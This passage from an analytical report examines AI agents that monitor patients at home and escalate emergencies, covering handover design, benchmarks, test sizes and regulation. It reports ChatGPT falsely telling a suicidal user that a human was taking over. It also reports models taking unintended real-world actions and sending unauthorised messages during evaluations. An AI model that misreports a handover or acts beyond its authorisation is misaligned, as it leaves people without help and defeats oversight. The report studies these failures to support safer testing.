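Kim and colleagues argue that an agent's alerts wear staff out less because they come with reasons. A nurse learns nothing new from an alert that blood pressure is above 140 if the patient's pressure is always high, but a swing of 50 points in a day may be worth a call. The argument is plausible, but they didn't measure how nurses responded to Sentinel's alerts over weeks of work.

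Good reasons can also cause the opposite problem, in which the nurse accepts the agent's rating without checking it. Suppose the agent misses 10% of emergencies and a nurse working independently misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss only 2%. If the nurse copies the agent, both miss the same 10%, and the human check adds nothing. A nurse who sees only flagged cases can't catch an emergency the agent didn't flag.

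The Sentinel study may show this influence. Two physicians re-rated 17 readings with Sentinel's reasoning in front of them. The original majority vote had been "not an issue" for nine of the readings, but neither physician gave any of them that rating. Sentinel may have detected problems that the first group missed, or its explanation may have persuaded the physicians. A second review without the explanation could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the study didn't include one.

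A monitoring service could measure over-reliance by adding invented cases with deliberately wrong ratings to the nurses' queue and counting how many they correct. It could also show each nurse the readings first and the agent's rating only after the nurse has entered their own. This would add a few seconds per case, so in an emergency the timers should keep running while the nurse enters a rating.

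### Agents that phone patients

Some companies now sell agents that phone patients for routine check-ins and pass the call to a nurse if an answer is worrying. Tele-HF tested a simpler version, in which patients called in themselves and answered questions on a keypad. An agent can ask follow-up questions and phone patients who forget to check in, but those patients may not pick up. In BEAT-HF, nurses completed only 68% of their scheduled calls over six months.

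The transfer to a nurse is the step most likely to fail. If the agent hangs up as soon as it dials the nurse, the patient may hear only ringing or a recorded message. The agent should stay on the line until the nurse has spoken to the patient, and call someone else if the nurse doesn't pick up.

Useful figures for judging human fallback would be how many patients needed a nurse, how many of them reached one, how long they waited, and what happened to the rest. An outside organisation should be able to check those figures against the phone records. A company's own count of completed calls or satisfied patients shows little about how well the fallback works.

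Monitoring can also give patients false confidence. The main harm the Tele-HF researchers anticipated was that patients would delay seeking urgent help because they expected the system to alert a clinician immediately, so the researchers told patients to contact their clinicians directly about anything urgent. They reported no such harm, but their automated line never told patients that someone was on the way.

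### When ChatGPT said that a human was taking over

A chatbot has made that kind of claim to a person in crisis. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas, died by suicide in July 2025 after talking to ChatGPT for more than four hours. *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, a CNN report by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, covers the conversations and the lawsuit his parents filed against OpenAI.

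Earlier that month, when Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT had replied, "i’m letting a human take over from here". When Shamblin asked whether it could do that, it said that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became serious. On the night of Shamblin's death, it again told him that a human would take over. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT doesn't appear to have this feature. It gave him a crisis line number only after about four and a half hours.

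OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the lawsuit and had updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to better recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. ChatGPT's explanation of the message may also be wrong, since a model's output isn't a reliable source on how the software around it works. The reporting doesn't establish how the false statement affected Shamblin.

A false claim that a nurse has taken over is dangerous whatever its cause, because a patient who believes help is coming has a reason to stop looking for it. The agent is also falsely reporting the completion of the one step that is supposed to catch its other errors. Instructions alone can't be trusted to prevent this, so fixed code should control the wording. Until a named person has joined, the patient should hear something like "I'm trying to reach a nurse. Nobody has answered yet. If you can, call an ambulance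 now." The software should announce a takeover only after the nurse joins, and it should give the nurse's name.

### What a handover must contain

Even when a person takes over quickly, the handoff can fail if the summary leaves out an important fact. One patient in the Sentinel study had an oxygen reading of 87% on a day of supervised exercise. The patient was between sessions at the time, and the last known resting level had been 94%. Sentinel and all three clinicians rated the case as urgent. A clinician's note described the safety measurements as acceptable, and a summary that mentioned only the exercise would make the reading look harmless.

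For the 74-year-old, the most dangerous omission might be the lung disease. A nurse or ambulance crew who knew only that oxygen was low might give a dangerous amount of it. The handover to the night nurse could look like this, with some newly invented details:

```
EVENT E-4471                                  Sent 02:15:20
DECISION   Ambulance call starts at 02:16:50 unless you cancel
PATIENT    Age 74, lives alone, COPD
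WHERE      14 Mill Lane, Flat 3B. Neighbour in 3A has a key
READINGS   Oxygen 84% at 02:15, usually 90% at night
           Falling since 00:40. Breathing 26, usually 18
CAUTION    Oxygen target in care plan: 88-92%
REFUSALS   None recorded
UNKNOWN    Whether the patient is awake. Signal quality
DONE       Alarm sounding, no reply so far
TOLD       Nobody else yet
RATING     Emergency (agent)
```

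The decision comes first because the nurse has only 90 seconds, and the agent's rating comes last so that the nurse sees the evidence before the conclusion. Fixed code should fill in as many lines as possible directly from the record and the sensors. It should write "unknown" where it has no value, because a reader can easily overlook a missing line. The agent can add a short explanation underneath, but essential facts such as the lung disease should have their own lines.

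Developers can test the summaries by asking clinicians to list the essential facts in a set of cases before the agent summarises them, then counting how many it leaves out. They need to count each type of fact separately, because an agent that includes 95% of the facts overall might still omit home oxygen treatment every time. That omission matters because the same oxygen level is more worrying in someone who is already receiving extra oxygen.

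A handover is complete when three things have happened:

1. A named person has accepted the case.
2. That person has repeated the essential facts correctly. For an ambulance call, these include the address and the COPD.
3. Someone able to help is with the patient or speaking to them.

Meeting the first condition is enough to stop the search for a responder, subject to the deadlines in the fixed code, but the agent should keep following the case until all three conditions are met. None had been met when the night nurse opened event E-4471. The dispatcher's acceptance at 02:18:30 met the first, and the crew's arrival at 02:31 met the third. If the nurse's shift had ended at 02:20, the next nurse would have needed a new handover, including the 83% reading and the fact that an ambulance was on its way.

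## What has been tested and what approval requires

Event E-4471 went through all seven steps, from a low reading to an ambulance crew at the door. No published evaluation appears to have tested a real agent on the whole sequence. The closest tests each cover a step or two. Two of them are general benchmarks. OpenAI's HealthBench scores models' replies to health conversations, and MedAgentBench, from Stanford researchers, tests how agents work with simulated hospital records.

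| Step | Closest evaluations | What they tested | Direct test of this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | VitalAgent, SuperSenseDoctor | Fixed code and a neural network | Yes, on recordings and constructed cases |
| 2. Judge urgency | Sentinel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, HealthBench | Claude Opus 4.6, a version of GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, on past readings and written cases |
| 3. Choose an action | The escalation audit, *PatientAgentBench* | Small open models; Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Yes, on synthetic cases |
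| 4. Check with the user | Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Partly, with healthy people playing patients |
| 5. Locate | The Samsung assistant | Small fine-tuned models | No, the test checked the tool call and not the place |
| 6. Contact | The Samsung assistant, MedAgentBench | Small fine-tuned models; Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others | No, simulated tools received every request |
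| 7. Confirm that someone has taken over | None | None | No |

No one has directly tested the last three steps, although an agent that fails at any of them can leave the patient without help. The evidence for the first four steps comes from different systems, and no model appears in all four rows, so the best results on urgency and on check-ins can't be combined into an estimate for any one agent.

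### Emergencies in HealthBench

HealthBench has 5,000 realistic dialogues and scoring criteria written by medical experts, according to *HealthBench*, UK Government BEIS's guide to running the test. Another language model marks each reply, adding points for each useful thing the reply does and deducting points for harmful ones.

One of its themes is emergency referral. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), which reuses this part of the benchmark, counts 482 conversations on the theme. In 453 of them, a majority of physicians chose a single category:

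| Physicians' category | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 139 | 31% |
| Emergency only under certain conditions | 180 | 40% |
| Not an emergency | 134 | 30% |

The conditional category is the largest, and the 02:10 reading would fit it well, because it is an emergency if the oxygen is really low and probably not if the clip has slipped. HealthBench accepts a reply that explains when to seek emergency care or asks for the missing fact. That is a fair standard for a chatbot, but an agent still has to find out which condition holds, and if the 74-year-old doesn't wake up, it has to act without knowing.

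*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* tests five models by having them give the probability of each category instead of a written reply. It measures unnecessary escalation by counting how often a model chooses immediate emergency care for conversations in the other two categories. A monitoring service would also need to know what share of the 139 emergencies the model placed in a less urgent category.

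OpenAI gives recent scores in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't report emergency referrals separately. The scores are out of 100 and adjusted for the length of the reply:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

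OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models, where further differences in score mean little, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. That version covers questions from clinicians, so models' faster progress on it is weak evidence of how well they respond to messages from a frightened patient.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 58 reflects the points its replies earned on the grading criteria, not the percentage of emergencies it handled correctly. Suppose the criteria for one emergency give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why the reading is dangerous, 3 for describing how to sit while waiting and 2 for listing what to tell the operator. A reply that does everything except mention the ambulance gets 10 out of 20, and so does a reply that consists only of "Call an ambulance now."

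Other medical benchmarks are stricter. *InclusionMed* (2026) counts a case in PhysicianBench, a test of clinical tasks, as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, although it reports partial credit on HealthBench Professional. An emergency agent needs all-or-nothing scoring, because an otherwise excellent call that gives the wrong address is still a failure. *InclusionMed* also counts runs that time out as failures, a rule worth copying for any agent that must act within a time limit.

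The length adjustment exists because long replies have more chances to earn points. GPT-6 Astra's average reply on HealthBench was 1,760 characters, or roughly 300 words. A patient who is short of breath might not read past the first sentence, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether they would.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench questions, grouped by theme, to score Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries earned 62.0% of the available points on emergency referrals, compared with 19.5% to 47.1% on the other themes. The researchers could check 146 of the emergency summaries for inaccurate or harmful content and found some in 13.0% of them, the lowest share for any theme.

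### Google's personal health agent

The largest evaluation of a health agent so far is missing from the table because it covers none of the seven steps directly. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, published in *Nature* in October, describe a Google research prototype that answers questions about health and fitness. It combines three agents:

- A data agent writes and runs code to analyse readings from a wearable device.
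- A medical agent interprets those results alongside blood tests and published research.
- A coaching agent helps the user set goals.

An orchestrator, which is also a language model, decides which of the three should work on a question and merges their answers.

Heydari and colleagues tested the prototype on 11 tasks, drawing on a study of 1,165 people who had shared Fitbit data, blood tests and questionnaires. Users and experts spent 1,350 hours on the evaluation. The main tests used Gemini 2 models, which were well behind Gemini 4, Google's current model when the paper appeared. The researchers also tried the data and medical agents with GPT and Claude models and found that the design helped those too.

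Given an ordinary prompt, Gemini scored only 5.3% for checking, in its analysis plans, whether there was enough data to answer a question. The data agent scored 66.5%. This gain is valuable for home monitoring, because a model that doesn't look for missing readings could easily treat a night with a loose clip as a normal night, but the agent still lost a third of the marks. Its code also passed only 75.5% of its tests on the first attempt and 79.0% after up to five corrections.

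The medical agent did less well at naming illnesses. When it read symptoms reported by 2,000 people aged 18 to 65, its first suggestion matched the person's eventual diagnosis in 46.1% of cases. Judging urgency is a different skill, since an agent can send the 74-year-old an ambulance without knowing whether the cause is a chest infection or a blood clot.

### What the 17% means

Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reported safety gaps in 17% of the agent's summaries. The figure comes from a task in which the medical agent wrote an overview of a person's health, without being asked a specific question, for 30 of the study's participants. Five clinicians reviewed the summaries:

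| Potential harm | Share |
|---|---|
| None or minimal | 83% |
| Mild | 15% |
| Moderate to severe | 2% |

The 17% is the sum of the last two rows. The percentages can't be shares of the 30 summaries, because 2% of 30 is less than one. They are more likely shares of the clinicians' individual ratings, in which case one clinician may have seen a danger that the others did not.

The clinicians rated what might happen if someone relied on the text, and nobody was harmed. The text summarized wearable data and blood tests, and the evaluation involved no deteriorating patient and no decision about whom to call. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would miss an emergency, and it isn't evidence that the agent escalates safely.

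Heydari and colleagues describe the agent as "not a diagnostic or clinical triage system". They want future versions to detect high-risk questions and either refuse them or hand them to a clinician. They also call for tests of both false reassurance and unnecessary escalation.

The present design would be too slow to use for the 02:15 case. The full system took an average of 205 seconds per reply, while a simpler single agent took 36. If the full system had started work on E-4471 at 02:15:00, its first reply would have arrived at about 02:18:25, five seconds before the dispatcher accepted the case in the earlier example.

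The evaluation also gives a reason not to rely on users' opinions. Health experts ranked the full system first in 66.7% of conversations, but users did so in 46.7%. Experts noticed differences in quality that users missed, and patients would find it even harder to notice that an agent had misjudged how urgent their case was.

### Working in a hospital record

MedAgentBench is closer to the software side of escalation. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) gave agents 300 physician-written tasks, such as finding a recent test result or ordering a medicine, in a simulated system with the records of 100 patients. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks. It completed 85% of those that only required looking something up and 54% of those that required changing the record.

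Those models are several generations old, and the strong workflow scores in *PatientAgentBench* suggest that newer ones would do much better. The gap between reading and acting is still a good reason to report the two separately. The benchmark includes no phone calls or deadlines, so even a perfect score would leave steps 5 to 7 untested.

### How many emergencies a test needs

A developer who wants to show that an agent rarely misses emergencies needs far more cases than any of these studies used. Let *p* be the true miss rate, and suppose that the agent faces *n* independent emergencies:

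```
Chance of no misses:              (1 − p)^n
Set it to 5% and solve for p:     p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
For n = 3,000:                    p = about 0.1%
```

If the true miss rate were 0.1%, the agent would get through 3,000 emergencies without a miss only 5% of the time. A clean run of 3,000 therefore supports a miss rate below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. Smaller tests support much weaker claims:

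| Emergencies, all caught | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 24 (as many as in the Sentinel study) | 11.7% |
| 139 (as many as in HealthBench) | 2.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even a model that recognised every emergency in HealthBench could still miss one in 50.

A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 emergencies, and two misses raise it to about 6,300. Even an agent with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss. The developer should therefore plan for a few misses and choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the claim of 95% confidence.

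### Repeated cases count for less

The formula requires independent emergencies, but most published tests reuse their cases. In the urology comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol did not undertriage in any of its 75 responses to emergencies, but these came from 25 vignettes, each presented three times. The miss rate would probably be below 3.9% if all 75 responses were independent, but that limit rises to 11.3% if the three responses to each vignette always agreed, because the test then had only 25 independent cases.

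The same problem would affect a developer who ran 300 scenarios ten times each. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the 3,000 runs would provide about as much information as 545 independent runs, and the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Changing the patient's name and age doesn't help much either. The scenarios need different illnesses, homes, contacts and faults.

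Tests with real patients still need large numbers. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced that Google had tested AMIE, a chatbot that takes medical histories, in a primary care clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to up to six of them. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The conversations also weren't emergencies, so they don't count towards the 3,000.

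### Where 0.1% is a sensible target

A 0.1% miss rate is a reasonable target for steps 5 to 7, but not for every step. Clinicians often disagree about which readings are emergencies, so a target stricter than 1% at step 2 might mostly measure agreement with whichever clinicians supplied the reference ratings. Once the agent has rated a case as an emergency, there is much less room for disagreement, because whether the address was right and whether somebody accepted the case are matters of fact. Fixed code also handles much of steps 5 to 7.

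Simulation is the only practical way to test a system on 3,000 emergencies before launch. If 500 monitored patients had one emergency each a year, a service would need six years to see that many.

False calls are easier to count because they happen on ordinary nights. By the same arithmetic, 30 patient-years without a false call would support a rate below one per 10 patient-years. A service with 500 patients could collect that much data in 22 days by running the agent silently, where it makes decisions but can't contact anyone and staff care for patients as before. The silent run would also show how many alerts the night nurse would receive.

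### An end-to-end test

A test of all seven steps could combine simulated homes with real people on the phone. Each run would start with a stream of sensor readings and end when somebody takes over the case or time runs out.

| Part | What the test provides | What goes wrong in some runs |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Overnight readings, a street address, a floor plan and a hub | The clip slips, or the patient is staying elsewhere |
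| Patient | Recorded or acted replies to the agent's questions | The patient is silent, confused or plays down the symptoms |
| Records and tools | A care plan, a contact list, a location lookup and messaging | A result is old, incomplete or late |
| Phone lines | Private lines to people playing the dispatcher, neighbour and daughter | The line drops, voicemail answers or the neighbour refuses |
| Monitoring staff | A nurse with other patients in the queue | The nurse is busy or doesn't respond |

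People who didn't build the agent should write the test cases and keep them secret. Otherwise the developers may tune the agent to the test's wording, as happened with the escalation audit's keyword controller. The cases should include quiet nights and harmless alarms, because without them an agent that always calls an ambulance would get a perfect score.

Researchers should introduce some faults one at a time to measure the effect of each. They should also introduce faults that share a cause, such as a failed phone service that blocks every call. In some runs, they should stop the language model itself to check whether the fixed code keeps running.

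Clinicians and dispatchers would set the passing conditions before the first run. For an emergency like the 74-year-old's, the agent might have to meet all of these within five minutes of the alert:

1. A dispatcher has accepted the case and given an incident number.
2. The dispatcher has written down the correct address, including the flat number.
3. The dispatcher knows about the COPD and any refusal of treatment.
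4. The agent has told nobody that help is coming without evidence.

E-4471 would pass on timing, because the dispatcher accepted it three and a half minutes after the alert. To test the address properly, another person could use the dispatcher's notes to mark the patient's door on the floor plan, which is close to what a crew has to do.

A single clock should record when the patient's oxygen level first fell, when the alert came, when each phone rang and when each person accepted or refused. Evaluators could use those times to tell whether the model or the nurse caused a delay, and to identify an agent that always passes but takes four minutes and 50 seconds.

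Testers should then run the same cases through a much simpler system, in which fixed code sounds the alarm, calls a nurse and reads out the address. If the agent does no better, there is little reason to accept the extra errors that a language model can make. A fair comparison would include difficult conversations, where the agent is most likely to be useful.

Recorded replies can't show whether the alarm would wake a sleeping patient. To test that, researchers could set it off in the homes of consenting older volunteers on a few unannounced nights. The share who sleep through it, or who wake and press the wrong button, would replace some of the invented figures in the calculation about silence.

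A full test would be labor-intensive but feasible. If each run took 15 minutes of people's time in total, 3,000 runs would take 750 hours. The evaluation of Google's personal health agent took 1,350 hours.

### Keeping the test away from real services

The test lines must be unable to connect to any outside number. Otherwise, an agent under test that found a real emergency number could send an ambulance to an invented patient. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that the company had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*).

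An agent told to ask for approval first still needs to be isolated. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces designed to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders fell from 12.9% to 8.4% when it also had a policy on when to seek approval, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 1.7% to 1.4%. The newer model is clearly better, but a rate of 1.4% would still mean about 42 unauthorised messages in 3,000 runs of similar difficulty.

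After the simulation, patients should enter the trial gradually. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a sequence of tests for its conversational system, first with patient actors, then in a supervised study at one medical centre, and then in a randomised study. For a monitoring agent, a nurse could join every call during the supervised stage, ready to take over at once. A randomised trial could then compare the agent with ordinary monitoring on the time until help arrives, unnecessary ambulance trips and hospital admissions.

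### Approval in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that classifies emergency calls or decides which calls get an ambulance first. An agent that rates the 02:15 event and decides whether to phone for an ambulance looks very much like a triage system, though home monitoring isn't listed by name. AI that an emergency call centre uses to rank its callers is a clearer case.

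The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs, document how the system works, and design it for human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and must understand the danger of relying on it too much. The Act also requires suitable accuracy and robustness but sets no maximum miss rate, so a developer would have to justify its own figure, such as 0.1%.

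These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including emergency triage, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, which can include medical devices.

During the delay, EU medical device law still applies to software intended to diagnose or monitor disease, but the delay leaves a gap in the rules specific to AI. The Act's duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when those duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a monitoring agent launched in 2027 could avoid some of the duties for years.

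### Time-critical alerts in the United States

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can review the reasons for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, doesn't extend this exemption to time-critical alerts because the professional may not have time to review the reasons.

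The night nurse in the 02:10 case had 90 seconds before the ambulance call began, which is hardly enough time to examine a night of readings and the model's reasoning. The agent would also have trouble meeting other conditions, because it analyses a continuous sensor signal and addresses the patient, a neighbour and a dispatcher as well as the nurse. A developer should therefore expect to need FDA authorisation. A "not for emergencies" label would be hard to reconcile with a function that calls an ambulance.

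The argument is stronger for a sorting agent such as Sentinel, because it gives its reasons to clinicians, who then decide. But its top level calls for contact within 60 minutes, and the FDA's treatment of it could depend on whether that counts as time-critical.

Authorisation doesn't require near-perfect detection. The FDA cleared Google's Loss of Pulse Detection in 2025, although the watch missed about a third of simulated events. But that feature is for people who would otherwise probably get no help. A patient already monitored by a nurse could be worse off if an unreliable agent took over the nurse's work.

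### The ARPA-H heart-care programme

The US government is also funding the development of a medical agent through ADVOCATE, a programme run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). The programme aims to produce the first agent authorised by the FDA to provide specialist care around the clock, in this case for heart disease. Despite its headline, Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026) reported in June that no such agent yet existed.

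The agent would connect to health records and wearable devices, book appointments, adjust medication, and support patients with diet and exercise. ARPA-H plans to choose several teams, drop the less promising ones after the first year, and reach authorisation in roughly three years, or about 2029.

The programme may settle questions that also affect emergency agents. One is whether the developer, the supervising clinician or the health system is responsible when an agent's action harms a patient, which Tech Times describes as unresolved. Another is what happens when the underlying model changes, as it did several times while researchers were evaluating Gemini 2. Tech Times reports that the FDA has been moving from one-time approval towards continuing oversight of AI tools. For a monitoring agent, that could mean repeating the simulated emergencies before every model update reaches patients.

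ADVOCATE describes care like that of the TIM-HF2 monitoring centre, which mostly adjusted treatment over days and weeks. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, so authorisation to adjust heart medication would not cover calling an ambulance for a patient with COPD.
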